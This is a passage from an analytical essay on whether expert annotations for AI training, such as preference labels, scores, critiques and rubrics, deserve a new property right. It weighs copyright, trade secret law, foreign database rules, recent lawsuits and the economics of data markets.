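The argument for this second market is somewhat circular, because a copier deprives the owner of a license fee only if it needed a license, which is the question the court is trying to answer. The argument is more convincing when sellers already charge for such data. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* reports that Thomson Reuters argued harm to both markets on appeal. In Brinsa's account, the appeals court decided this factor because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own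 market. The clearest support for a protected market in training data therefore comes from the trial court, whose opinions don't bind other judges.

Copyright Alliance's *Amicus Briefs in 'Thomson Reuters v. Ross' Case* summarizes a brief in which a competitor of Thomson Reuters warned that publishers would stop writing headnotes if rivals could copy them freely. This is plausible because publishers fund headnotes from subscriptions, and a rival that used them to sell a cheaper service could reduce that income. But the competitor has headnotes of its own to protect. Its prediction also concerns lost subscribers, so it is little evidence of whether fees for training data would lead anyone to write more.

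The case may not be over. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026) reports that Ross asked in October for more time to seek a rehearing by the full court. Ross has since petitioned for the rehearing, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The court does not seem to have ruled on the petition by early December 2026.

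### The grades nobody fought over

Thomson Reuters sued over its editors' work, and the infringement ruling covers only the headnotes that reappeared in the memo questions. Neither court decided whether anyone owned the labels "great," "good," "topical" and "irrelevant."

But the labels depended partly on Westlaw. The passages marked "great" were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote behind the question. In those cases, a Westlaw editor had already judged that the passage supported the point of law, and the memo repeated that judgment as a grade. If LegalEase had written its own questions and used Westlaw only to find the great passages, Bibas would have had no copied wording to compare.

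If another start-up had obtained Ross's 25,000 memos and copied only the grades, matching them to the public opinions, it would have gotten for free much of the benefit of the lawyers' time that Ross paid for. The incentive argument is about this kind of copying, and the case leaves open whether it is legal.

### Five kinds of annotation

The same rules apply to the insulin question, where answer A dealt with the patient's fear of needles and answer B did not. Suppose a stranger obtains a vendor's file and copies part of it. Leaving fair use aside, the likely legal position is as follows.

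| What the stranger copies | Likely position under US copyright |
|---|---|
| A preference label: "A" | Free to copy |
| A score: 4 out of 5 | Probably free, but open to argument |
| A written critique of B | The wording has copyright; the medical points are free |
| A rubric | The full text usually has copyright; a short criterion may not |
| A chosen set of 10,000 labels | A creative selection has copyright; each label is free |

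The effort the physician may have put into choosing A doesn't count toward copyright, and there is hardly any other way to write down her choice. The vendor could use the marble argument to compare her choice to an editor's selection of a passage, but an editor makes a new, shorter text from a long one, while the physician picks one of two complete, existing answers. If a clinician wrote the patient's question, it can have its own copyright. The two answers probably can't, because a model wrote them and American copyright requires a human author.

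A 1-to-5 score is a harder case. The physician's 4 is a professional estimate rather than a measurement, and another physician might have given a 3, so a court could find enough creativity in it. Merger is the bigger obstacle, since anyone who wants to report her estimate has to write "4". A vendor would have a better case if its physicians had weighed many considerations without a formula, and a worse one for the 22 points that answer A earned under the rubric, because that total is simple addition.

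Her written critique of B is much easier to classify. A paragraph explaining why the reply would leave a frightened patient more frightened is original, and *Ross* suggests that light rewording would not make copying it lawful. But another physician is free to read it, agree that B should have mentioned the needles, and write her own critique saying so.

Corrections are similar when the expert adds sentences. When she only cuts, she leaves a shorter version of a text she didn't write, as the editor of a verbatim headnote does. Bibas would presumably have found some originality in a trimmed draft, and the appeals court left the point undecided. This could matter because the doctors in *Editing with AI* mostly trimmed the drafts they changed.

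Rubrics combine several of these problems. The criterion "Addresses the fear of needles" is five words long and hard to reword, and the 6 points attached to it are a bare number. Choosing those six criteria from the dozens a physician might have used is more creative. A competitor that copied a file of 2,000 complete rubrics would probably infringe, but one whose own physicians wrote new criteria from the same medical guidelines would not.

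However, copyright does not protect most of what makes a rubric valuable. The instruction to check whether an answer deals with the patient's fear can be given to a judge model in many different wordings. A competitor could have a language model rewrite all 2,000 rubrics for very little money. This would be legally risky if the new versions followed the old ones as closely as Ross's questions followed the headnotes, or kept the same criteria and weights throughout. But a more thorough rewrite would keep less of the protected expression, and the rubrics might still work about as well.

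Suppose a vendor's physicians chose the set of 10,000 labels from 50,000 it had collected, picking the most instructive cases, such as those where the friendlier answer is the dangerous one. That selection is probably original, and copying all of it would infringe. Someone who took only the 3,000 labels about diabetes and sorted them differently would have a good defense. Bibas applied the principle that the less protectable expression a work contains, the closer a copy must be to infringe.

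A vendor that released all 50,000 labels would have made no selection, and one that kept every question on which models score below some cutoff would have made only a mechanical selection. Bibas found Westlaw's topic system original even if a computer program did most of the sorting, because Thomson Reuters had chosen one of many sensible ways to organize the law. That involved far more choice than setting a single numerical cutoff does.

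### Training on copied rubrics

Fair use still matters for critiques, rubrics and creative selections. Westlaw's editors wrote the headnotes in *Ross* for lawyers to read, whereas a vendor writes rubrics to train and test models. A developer that copied the rubrics to train a model would be using them for their original purpose, so it would have a harder time than Ross did on the first fair use factor, the purpose and character of the use.

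The fourth factor would also be difficult for the developer. Vendors already license ready-made rubrics, so a court would not have to speculate about a future market for training data. And the developer could hire its own physicians, so it couldn't easily claim that it needed to copy.

A developer that copied a vendor's rubrics could still argue fair use. Rubrics are practical documents, which helps on the second factor, the nature of the copyrighted work. The developer's chatbot also doesn't compete with the vendor the way Ross competed with Westlaw, although a developer that copies rubrics has no need to buy them. A university researcher who copied the same rubrics to study whether they match physicians' judgments would have a better claim, because the research is noncommercial and has a different purpose.

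None of this is settled for chatbots. Both courts stressed that Ross's search engine did not generate text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test almost immediately how far the reasoning extends. Technology companies argue in dozens of pending suits that generative models turn their training material into something new. That argument would be awkward to make about a rubric, since its author meant it for training.

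### What is already owned

In the United States, then, premise 2 is mostly false for annotations written in prose and mostly true for bare judgments. Critiques, substantial additions to a draft and full rubrics are normally copyrighted as soon as the expert writes them, and under the contracts described earlier the copyright usually passes to the vendor or the developer. Copyright doesn't protect individual preference labels, and probably doesn't protect single scores either. It protects a large set of labels or scores only if someone selected or arranged them with a little creativity, and then mainly against wholesale copying.

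Mercor's ready-made tasks are largely written text, so copyright already protects most of this kind of speculative work. A new property right would add more protection for producers of plain preference labels. It could also protect rubrics against thorough rewriting, but only by covering the medical requirements themselves as well as the wording. Unless lawmakers drafted it carefully, such a right would stop other physicians from writing down what they already know.

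Even where copyright law allows people to copy preference labels, they can't do so without access to the file. If a developer keeps its labels secret, trade secret law may also help it against people who take them by improper means.

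## Secrecy, contracts and laws against unfair copying

Trade secret law can protect the preference labels that copyright does not, as long as their holder keeps them secret. It does not require originality, so it covers a column of As and Bs just as it covers a written critique.

### What a trade-secret claim requires

The main federal trade secret statute in the United States is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and nearly every state has a similar law. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's article *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains the federal definition. Information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The owner must also prove misappropriation, for example by theft or by breach of a promise of secrecy. A later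 recipient is also liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that the information came from someone who had misappropriated it.

An annotation set held by one developer usually qualifies as a trade secret. A rival with a copy of the 2,000 diabetes rubrics would save $450,000 and the time it takes to recruit physicians, so the file is valuable partly because rivals lack it. Nobody can read the rubrics off the finished chatbot. The reasonable measures to keep the file secret are mostly routine. The developer restricts access to it, and the vendor has its physicians sign confidentiality agreements. The file stays secret even if a hundred physicians have each seen part of it, as long as they all promised not to share it.

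The developer also has to show that rivals couldn't readily have found out the contents themselves. Debevoise's *Trade Secrets Spotlight Newsletter* (2026) describes *Comet v. XP Power*, in which a federal appeals court reversed a $40 million verdict because the trial judge had told the jury that the defendant had to prove the secrets were readily ascertainable. Federal law makes the owner prove they weren't. (California's statute does put this burden on the defendant, but Comet had dropped its state claim.) For the diabetes rubrics, the developer could point to the 2,000 hours its physicians spent writing them. It would have a weaker case for labels on questions that any medical student could answer in an afternoon.

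Courts also expect the owner to specify what the secret is. In *Wilbur-Ellis v. Gompert*, another decision in Debevoise's newsletter, a company lost because it had listed only broad categories such as pricing and customer information. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, may give owners more time. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that in *Quintara* (2025) the court treated whether a secret had been specified well enough as a question of fact, best resolved after the two sides have exchanged evidence. Either way, a developer can identify an annotation file by its name and number of rows. A vendor would struggle to describe its skill at finding good cardiologists as precisely, so the law protects finished annotations better than the know-how behind them.

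An owner who wins can get an injunction, compensation for its losses and a share of what the copier gained. If the copying was willful and malicious, the court can award up to twice those damages in addition. The statute also covers some copying abroad. According to Debevoise, the court in *dmarcian v. DMARC Advisor* applied it to a Dutch company that had taken data from American servers and used it to compete for American customers. This may matter more as the trade spreads, since The Information reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year.

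### Where the protection ends

Trade secret law doesn't stop a rival from hiring its own physicians to grade the same public questions. HealthBench's physicians agreed on about three-quarters of verdicts, so the rival might well produce most of the same labels, which it could use freely. A new property right modeled on copyright would also allow this independent grading. Only a right modeled on patents would prevent it, but that right would also let the first doctor to grade an answer stop every other doctor from grading it the same way.

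Publication is a more serious limit. Suppose a developer publishes a vendor's rubrics in breach of its contract. Trade secret law probably lets the vendor sue a rival that saw the news and hurried to download the file, even if the rival had no contract. But six months later, a start-up that promised nothing may find the rubrics on a public website, under a different name and with no sign of where they came from. It may have no reason to suspect a leak, and by then the rubrics may be too widely known to count as a secret. Beck Reed Riden discusses a similar start-up, which builds on an open model of disputed origin, and finds it unclear when a company so far from the original breach has a duty to investigate.

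Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training datasets. According to JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade Secret Defense*, xAI sued over what it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", and in March a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continues. The effect on annotations is probably small, because a rival that reads that physicians graded medical answers in 2025 still doesn't have the grades.

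A vendor's trade secret claim weakens more gradually as it sells to more customers. No fixed number of customers ends a trade secret, and software companies license secret code to many customers under confidentiality terms. But to qualify as a trade secret, information must be valuable because others don't know it. If all five top AI labs license one of Mercor's ready-made datasets, a defendant could argue that the industry already knows what is in it.

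Data that people can look up piece by piece may keep some protection against bulk copying. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), which Beck Reed Riden describes, the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Each quote was public, but the appeals court held that taking so many by machine could still be improper. A vendor that lets customers browse sample tasks could use this argument against someone who scraped the whole catalog, but it would be less useful if a customer had leaked the file.

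### Three ways that know-how escapes

In September 2025, Scale AI sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, a former Scale manager who had joined Mercor the month before. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports Scale's allegation that Ling downloaded over 100 confidential files, some about Scale's plans for a major customer, and gave them to Mercor. According to Gizmodo, Scale says he saved them to a personal Google Drive after meeting Mercor's chief executive, and pitched Mercor to the customer while he still worked for Scale. Mercor denied wrongdoing and offered to have the files destroyed. Claims Journal (2025) reports a further allegation that Mercor kept Ling on the same customer's account.

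These documents were about customers and products, and a rival vendor could use them to win the next order. Trade secret law covers them, though a property right in annotations wouldn't, and courts can enforce it quickly. Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco barred one data-labeling company from using, disclosing or destroying information it had allegedly obtained while interviewing and hiring another's employee. The facts resemble Scale's suit, but the notice doesn't name the companies, so this could be a different case.

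The law protects know-how much less when it is in an employee's head. xAI sued OpenAI after eight of its employees left for OpenAI at around the same time, and Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case twice. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* reports that in her first ruling she found no allegations that OpenAI itself had induced anyone to steal. In June 2026 she ended the case in her court, reasoning that asking a new hire about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. A manager who knows how to write clear grading instructions can therefore take that skill to a competitor. A right in the annotations wouldn't change this, and a right broad enough to change it would make it hard for annotation staff to switch jobs.

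Mercor's 2026 data breach is closer to the copying that the incentive argument is about. A hacking group planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their programs to AI models. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected. A second group, Lapsus$, said it had taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Unconfirmed reports suggested that customers' datasets and details of their secret projects had also leaked.

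Meta stopped working with Mercor after a data breach. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, and that the breach led to a class action covering more than 40,000 people. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), an automatically generated summary, reports at least seven class actions and lists biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers among the exposed material. A property right in annotations would not help these contractors, whose complaint is about privacy.

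Such a right would add little against the hackers either, because they had already broken criminal law and are hard to find. A developer that knowingly trained on the stolen files would already be liable under trade secret law, and after so much publicity it could hardly claim not to know they were stolen. A new right would help mainly if the annotations resurfaced years later in a merged dataset and a developer unknowingly trained on them. That could happen, but there seems to be no public report of anyone training on the stolen files.

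The breach doesn't seem to have made investors doubt that Mercor could protect its data. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was already discussing twice its previous valuation in July, and it raised money at that price in November. Losing Meta was presumably still expensive, and it gives every vendor a reason to spend more on security.

The third example involves no theft. After Meta invested in Scale AI in June 2025, Scale's chief executive left to work on AI at Meta but stayed on Scale's board. Scale also worked for Meta's rivals, so it knew a good deal about which abilities they were trying to improve. Fortune (2025) relays reports that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties and that Microsoft and xAI were looking to pull back. Fortune also reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale, within days of its finance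 chief signaling that the company would continue it.

None of these reports says that Meta saw a rival's data. The customers feared what Meta might learn from the orders themselves. If a lab suddenly asks for 5,000 rubrics on tax law, the vendor's owner can guess what the lab's next model is supposed to do without reading any of them. A property right in the rubrics would give the lab no claim over that guess. A contract could have required Scale to keep customers' projects from its investors, or let customers leave without a penalty if Scale changed hands. In practice, the customers took their orders elsewhere, and Claims Journal reports that OpenAI turned to Mercor.

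### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of what annotations taught a model without seeing the annotations. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to an existing model, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Beck Reed Riden reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Elon Musk testified in court that xAI, an American company, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

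The law is unsettled. A competitor may normally buy a product and study it, and anyone who pays can use a chatbot. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use the chatbots' answers to build competing models, and a court might apply *Compulife* to questions sent in such huge numbers. Beck Reed Riden found no published decision that directly addresses the issue.

A right in the underlying labels probably wouldn't help. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot with the insulin rubric, and it learns to mention fine needles when a patient is frightened. A rival trains its own model on 10,000 of the chatbot's answers, and that model learns to reassure patients too. But the rival has never seen the rubric or the physician's choice between A and B. It has copied behavior that the rubric helped to produce, along with the effects of everything else in the chatbot's training data.

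Lawmakers could extend the right to any model whose behavior came indirectly from protected annotations, but the physician's contribution would then be almost impossible to trace. A second developer's model might also mention needles after training on an ordinary textbook. The developer whose model was copied has a better claim than the physician or vendor because it can identify the accounts and questions used to copy the model. If lawmakers want to stop distillation, a rule about bulk access to models would address it more directly than a right in labels.

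Written corrections may be an exception. Beck Reed Riden describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to expand plot summaries into full passages. The models then reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of books left out of that fine-tuning, so they must have memorized the text during earlier training. Someone might similarly recover expert answers that a developer had used for supervised fine-tuning, though not bare preference labels, which contain no passage to recover. Copyright already covers most of the wording of such answers.

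### Japan and South Korea

Trade secret law is weakest for data that a company sells to many customers. Some countries have rules that cover such data, but these forbid only particular kinds of unfair conduct and do not give the company a general right to stop others from using the data.

Japan added such a rule to its Unfair Competition Prevention Act in 2018, and it took effect in July 2019. It protects "shared data with limited access", meaning a significant amount of technical or business data that a company keeps electronically, controls with measures such as passwords, and regularly provides to specific customers. The data need not be original or secret. A catalog of preference labels that a vendor licensed to twenty developers through password-protected accounts would probably qualify. At first the rule excluded all data that the holder managed as secret, so neither this rule nor trade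 secret law protected such data if it was already publicly known. An amendment that took effect in April 2024 narrowed the exclusion to actual trade secrets.

The rule forbids taking the data by theft, fraud or other wrongful means, and using or disclosing it afterwards. A customer who lawfully received the data breaks the rule by passing it on in order to profit wrongfully or harm the holder. If the customer keeps the data but misuses it, the holder must also show that the customer breached a duty about how to handle it. An outsider is liable for acquiring the data only if it knew of the wrongdoing. An outsider that learns of the wrongdoing later may keep using the data but may not disclose it beyond what its original deal allowed. The rule does not cover data identical to information that is free to the public.

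A holder can ask a court for an injunction and damages, but the rule carries no criminal penalties, unlike Japan's trade secret law. Using stolen labels to train a model would violate the rule, but there is no separate ban on selling products made with the stolen data. A holder that discovers the theft after training may therefore be unable to stop sales of the finished model. This is a big weakness for annotations, because most of their benefit is in the model by then.

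South Korea adopted a similar rule in 2021, which took effect in April 2022. It also covers large amounts of electronic data that a business provides to specific customers and doesn't keep secret, and it forbids much the same acts. It adds a ban on supplying tools to get around the technical measures that protect the data, the only part of the rule with criminal penalties. For other violations, a holder can seek an injunction and damages in court or complain to the government's intellectual property office, which can investigate. A complaint could suit a small vendor that can't afford a long lawsuit.

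Court judgments under either rule seem to be rare, and there appears to be no study of whether the rules led companies to produce more data. Cases may be rare because the rules deter copying, or because contracts already deal with most of it. An effect would be particularly hard to detect in South Korea, where copyright law has given database producers a separate five-year right since 2003. South Korean courts could also apply an older, general ban on free-riding, which they used to award the travel company Yanolja 1 billion won from a rival in a scraping dispute that began before the new rule.

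### China's registration certificates

China's national intellectual property office began piloting dataset registration in eight provinces and cities in late 2022 and later added more. A company describes a dataset, where the data came from and how it processed them, and receives a certificate. The certificate is evidence that the company lawfully holds the data, and a court may accept this evidence unless an opponent rebuts it. It doesn't create a property right like a patent.

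One of the best-known cases involves AI training data. Datatang, a Beijing data company, had recorded about 1,500 hours of Mandarin speech and released 200 hours for noncommercial use. Another company, Yinmu, offered those 200 hours for download on its website. In 2024 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court accepted Datatang's certificate as initial evidence of its interest in the data. The released part was no longer secret, and the court didn't find enough originality for copyright. But it ruled for Datatang under the general clause of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law because Yinmu had ignored the terms of the release. Datatang received only about 100,000 yuan ($14,000).

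The case matters for expert annotations because the court protected published data against a company that had not negotiated a contract. American trade secret law would not have protected the part of the data that Datatang released, and a claim in the United States would have depended on whether Datatang's license terms bound Yinmu. But the injunction would usually be worth more than the $14,000 award, which would pay for only about 90 hours of a physician's work at $150 an hour, so a vendor would hardly make a new dataset in the hope of such awards.

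China revised the statute in 2025, adding a specific ban on obtaining and using another business's lawfully held data by improper means, such as fraud or breaking technical controls. The ban took effect that October. Victims can sue for damages and regulators can impose fines, whether or not the data is registered. The pilot regions have issued thousands of registration certificates, and some companies have used them to support loan applications. The certificates may help a data company raise money, but their number doesn't show how many of the datasets would have existed without the program.

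### The American database bills

The United States came close to a law of this kind. The House of Representatives passed a database bill, H.R. 2652, in 1998, but the Senate did not. In 2003 supporters tried again with a narrower one, H.R. 3261, the Database and Collections of Information Misappropriation Act. It would have made a company liable for knowingly making a substantial part of someone else's database available to others in commerce without permission, if three further conditions held:

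- the producer had spent substantial money or time on the database;
- the copying was time-sensitive and the copy displaced the producer's revenue in the same market;
- free-riding would so reduce the incentive to produce the database that its existence or quality would be substantially threatened.

The bill would have let the producer sue for an injunction and damages. Anyone could still have gathered the same information independently, and the bill made allowances for research institutions and news reporting.

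Under the last condition, the producer must prove something close to premise 3 of the incentive argument in each case. The cardiology producer might succeed, because it needs several customers to recover $1 million. The producer of the commissioned diabetes rubrics would find it much harder, because one customer had already paid the full cost. The bill also covered only making data available to others. A website that resold the cardiology data would have been liable, but a developer that privately trained on a copy probably would not have been, even though training is the main use of such data.

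The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill in early 2004. The Energy and Commerce Committee opposed it and backed a weaker alternative, H.R. 3872, which left enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission. Libraries, universities and some technology companies had fought database protection for years, and some critics doubted that Congress could protect facts that *Feist* had left free. Neither bill reached a vote in the full House. Since the rule never took effect, we can't tell from this history how it would have changed the supply of data.

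### Which annotation sets remain exposed

For most expert annotations, premise 2 is false in practice. A developer that commissions labels and keeps them on its own servers has trade secret protection, even though copyright gives it almost no protection. A vendor that licenses a dataset to a few developers can bind each of them by contract and can usually sue outsiders who knowingly use a stolen copy. In Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, lawyers say that AI companies rely on trade secret suits partly because they have relatively little other intellectual property protection. This is some evidence of gaps elsewhere in the law, but it also suggests that companies find trade secret law worth using.

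The premise is closer to true for labels and scores that a vendor sells widely. Copyright doesn't cover them individually, secrecy gets harder to prove with each sale, and one careless customer can release the whole file. Written rubrics in the same catalog are safer, unless someone rewrites them thoroughly. The Japanese rule would partly close this gap by making it unlawful to take the data wrongfully or knowingly acquire a stolen copy, even if the data wasn't secret.

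A vendor would still have no claim against a start-up that finds a renamed file without knowing it was leaked, unless the vendor had a right that binds innocent recipients. Everyone who downloads a public dataset, including university researchers who have never dealt with a vendor, would then have to find out where every label came from to be safe from such claims.

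## When a property right would lead to new datasets

Premise 3 of the incentive argument is that copying leads producers to make fewer datasets than buyers would jointly pay for. Whether a property right would change this depends largely on how many developers want a dataset and how much each would pay for it.

Suppose a vendor is thinking of hiring cardiologists to grade 10,000 answers at $100 each, for a total cost of $1 million. The table shows four possible patterns of demand and the most the vendor could earn under each if it charged every buyer the same price and nobody could copy the dataset.

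| Case | Value to each developer | Total value | Most revenue at one price |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | $3 million to one developer | $3 million | $3 million |
| (b) | $300,000 to each of five | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| (c) | $150,000 to each of five | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| (d) | $650,000, $550,000, $300,000, $50,000 and $50,000 | $1.6 million | $1.1 million |

### Four patterns of demand

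In case (a), the developer commissions the grades and comes out $2 million ahead, with or without a property right. Most expert annotation seems to be commissioned this way. If four other developers would each gain $300,000 from a copy, a right could block use worth $1.2 million without adding any grades. The exception is a developer that wants the data mainly because its rivals don't have it.

Case (b) is the cardiology example from the incentive argument, in which the vendor sells five licences at $250,000 each. Four licences at that price would cover the $1 million cost, so the vendor doesn't need perfect protection. With only three paying customers, it would lose $100,000 even at the full $300,000 each. A right therefore leads to this dataset only if it raises the number of paying customers from three or fewer to at least four.

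In case (c), no property right helps. Stopping copiers lets the vendor collect more of the data's value to developers, but that value is only $750,000. If nobody else benefits from the grades, the vendor is correct not to make them.

In case (d), the vendor needs a price that covers its $1 million cost. At $650,000 it sells one licence, at $300,000 it sells three for $900,000, and at $50,000 it sells five for $250,000. Only a price of $550,000 covers the cost, bringing in $1.1 million from two developers. The other three go without data that is worth $400,000 to them, although giving them copies would cost almost nothing. The right still does some good, because the data is worth $1.2 million to the two developers who get it, a net gain of $200,000. If all five could use it, the net gain would be $600,000. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962), a classic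 paper on why markets produce too little knowledge, made the general point that a property right pays for an invention by restricting its use.

The vendor might try to reach the smaller developers with a cheaper version, but *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* (2026) points out that buyers can combine cheap versions to recover an expensive one. If the vendor sold random fifths of the dataset at a low price, a large developer could open several accounts and assemble most of it. The vendor could prevent this by giving every buyer of the cheap version the same 2,000 answers.

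*Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024) identifies a different problem, which is that buyers can work around the limits of a cheaper dataset. The paper uses the example of AI companies that want data to improve their safety classifiers. Suppose one company's classifier wrongly flags 20 of 100 safe responses and misses 40 of 100 harmful ones. A vendor offers a cheap dataset that fixes all the misses but only 55 percent of the false alarms. The company can retune its classifier to let everything through, so that all its errors are misses, and the cheap dataset then corrects every one of them. In this example, the vendor does best by selling only the full dataset at a single price. The paper proves that this holds more generally under certain conditions, including that the seller has no competitors and can't observe how good each buyer's own data is.

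A vendor can often tell who the buyer is, though, and can offer universities a discount under a contract that forbids them to pass the data on.

### Contracts, consortia and public money

Vendors already sell some data as in case (b). Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people at AI labs and start-ups about reinforcement learning environments. These are simulated workplaces in which a model attempts tasks and a grader, sometimes a judge model with a rubric, scores the result. A task typically costs $200 to $2,000. Vendors sell environments and tasks either exclusively to one lab or to several, and two founders independently said exclusive deals cost four to five times as much.

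This ratio fits the example well. A vendor that charges $250,000 for an ordinary licence would want $1 million to $1.25 million for an exclusive one, which is what it would earn from four or five ordinary sales. The premium could also reflect what a lab will pay to keep the data from its rivals. Either way, several labs buy the same tasks without any special right in annotations. The evidence is weaker for bare grades because environments, unlike grades, contain software, which copyright protects.

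The five developers in case (b) could instead form a consortium and order the dataset together. Each would pay $200,000 for data worth $300,000 to it. To discourage anyone from waiting for a free copy, the vendor could promise to start only when all five had signed. But this would give each developer a veto. One could refuse to pay more than $50,000, and the others might agree to pay $237,500 each because that is still less than the data is worth to them.

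A consortium could do better than a single price in case (d). If the members paid $400,000, $350,000, $200,000, $25,000 and $25,000, they would cover the cost, each would gain, and all five would have the data. But each member would want to understate how much it valued the dataset. Members would also have to tell their rivals what they planned to train, and customers left Scale AI over a similar worry. Antitrust law could also be an obstacle, since competitors that buy together might use the arrangement to hold down experts' pay.

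A public agency could pay the $1 million and publish the grades. All the developers could then use them, as could university groups that can't afford a licence. Case (d) would then produce the full gain of $600,000. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of molecular structures, as an example of the open datasets that public funding, mandates and voluntary contributions support.

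The agency would have to guess which datasets are worth making. In case (c) it might spend $1 million on grades worth $750,000, a mistake that a vendor risking its own money would try hard to avoid. But data can also be worth more than developers would pay for it. If the grades in case (c) made medical answers safer, and patients gained $400,000 that developers could not charge for, the total value would be $1.15 million. The dataset would then be worth making, and public funding could pay for it. A right against copying would not be enough, because a vendor could still collect at most $750,000 from developers.

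### How buyers judge data they haven't seen

Developers often don't know what a dataset is worth to them, although the analysis so far has assumed they do. One reason is Arrow's information paradox. A buyer can't judge information without seeing it, but once it has seen the information it no longer needs to pay. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that if the seller avoids this problem by keeping the information hidden, buyers will pay only an average price, and sellers of the best information will leave the market.

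This can stop case (b) from working even if copying is impossible. Suppose developers believe that one vendor in three pads its datasets with worthless grades, and they can't tell which. A developer will then pay at most $200,000 for a dataset that would be worth $300,000 if honest. Five licences at that price bring in exactly $1 million. If developers become any more suspicious, an honest vendor won't hire the cardiologists.

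A property right could make the vendor more willing to show its data. Arrow noted that the paradox would disappear if the seller kept the rights to the use of the information. The vendor could hand over all 10,000 grades for a trial, and the developer would have to pay to keep a model trained on them. But a confidentiality agreement can impose the same terms, because the vendor knows who is asking for the trial. The property right would add protection mainly if the grades reached someone who hadn't signed. To enforce either one, the vendor would have to discover that the developer had kept using the grades, which is difficult when training happens in private.

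Arrow's paradox is probably milder for annotations than for inventions. An engineer may remember a new method after reading about it once, but a buyer who browses 10,000 grades on a vendor's website won't memorize them. Rubrics are closer to inventions, because a reader can learn the idea behind a clever criterion.

Buyers have several ways to check quality without a new property right. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), which models the market for medical data, describes buyers asking for sample extracts before signing a contract. These buyers also pay more for data from prestigious hospitals, partly because they expect better coverage of rare cases.

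Samples can mislead if the vendor chooses them. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes an extreme case in which an order worth 5 million yuan (more than $700,000) passed through layers of subcontractors until the price was 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Workers labeled the first 5 percent carefully and padded the rest.

The buyer can solve this by picking the sample at random. If a tenth of the 10,000 grades are worthless, a sample of 50 has about a 99.5 percent chance (1 − 0.9^50) of including at least one of them, and the vendor reveals only 0.5 percent of its data. Finding them still requires a cardiologist who can recognize a worthless grade.

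A trusted tester can inspect the whole dataset. In the system described in *Data Valuation and Selection in a Federated Model Marketplace* (2025), a platform instead works with sellers to train models without direct access to their raw data. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), special hardware can run a program on hidden data and release only a chosen result. A developer could use it to learn how much a dataset improves its model without seeing the grades. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) uses a language model as the inspector. The model reads the information and decides whether to buy it, and its memory of the document can then be erased, unlike a human inspector's.

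Reputation matters most when a vendor hopes for repeat business. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), Chinese developers train a model with and without a supplier's data, compare the results, and blacklist suppliers whose data is bad. A buyer can also make payment depend on the quality of the delivered data. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) describes an auction in which sellers state the quality of their data and the buyer checks the claim after delivery, which gives sellers less reason to exaggerate. New vendors benefit less from reputation because they have no record. They also have the most need to let customers look at their data, so a property right might help them a little more than it would help Mercor.

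### A model in which strong rights still fall short

The incentive argument assumes that producers who own their work will be paid enough to make it well. In *Market Design for AI*, Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026) dispute this for creative works such as writing and art. They argue that creators put in too little effort both when AI companies can take their work for free and when creators have strong property rights. A later version by Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) works out the mathematics in more detail.

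In the later version, the best answer to a user's question is an unknown number X. Each creator i produces a work that amounts to an estimate of it:

$$s_i = X + \varepsilon_i + \beta_i \eta$$

The term ε is the creator's own error. Its variance is 1/h, where h is her effort, so it falls as she works harder. The term η is an error that creators share, such as a common prejudice, and β measures how far a particular creator follows it. Effort costs her (c/2)h², so each extra unit costs more than the last.

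A single AI company offers each creator a price p per unit of effort. She works until one more unit would cost her as much as it pays, so her effort is h = p/c. The company combines all the works into one estimate of X. Its revenue equals the estimate's precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error, and its profit is revenue minus what it pays creators.

If the company can take works for free, p is zero, so h is zero too. Creators make no effort and produce nothing of value to the company.

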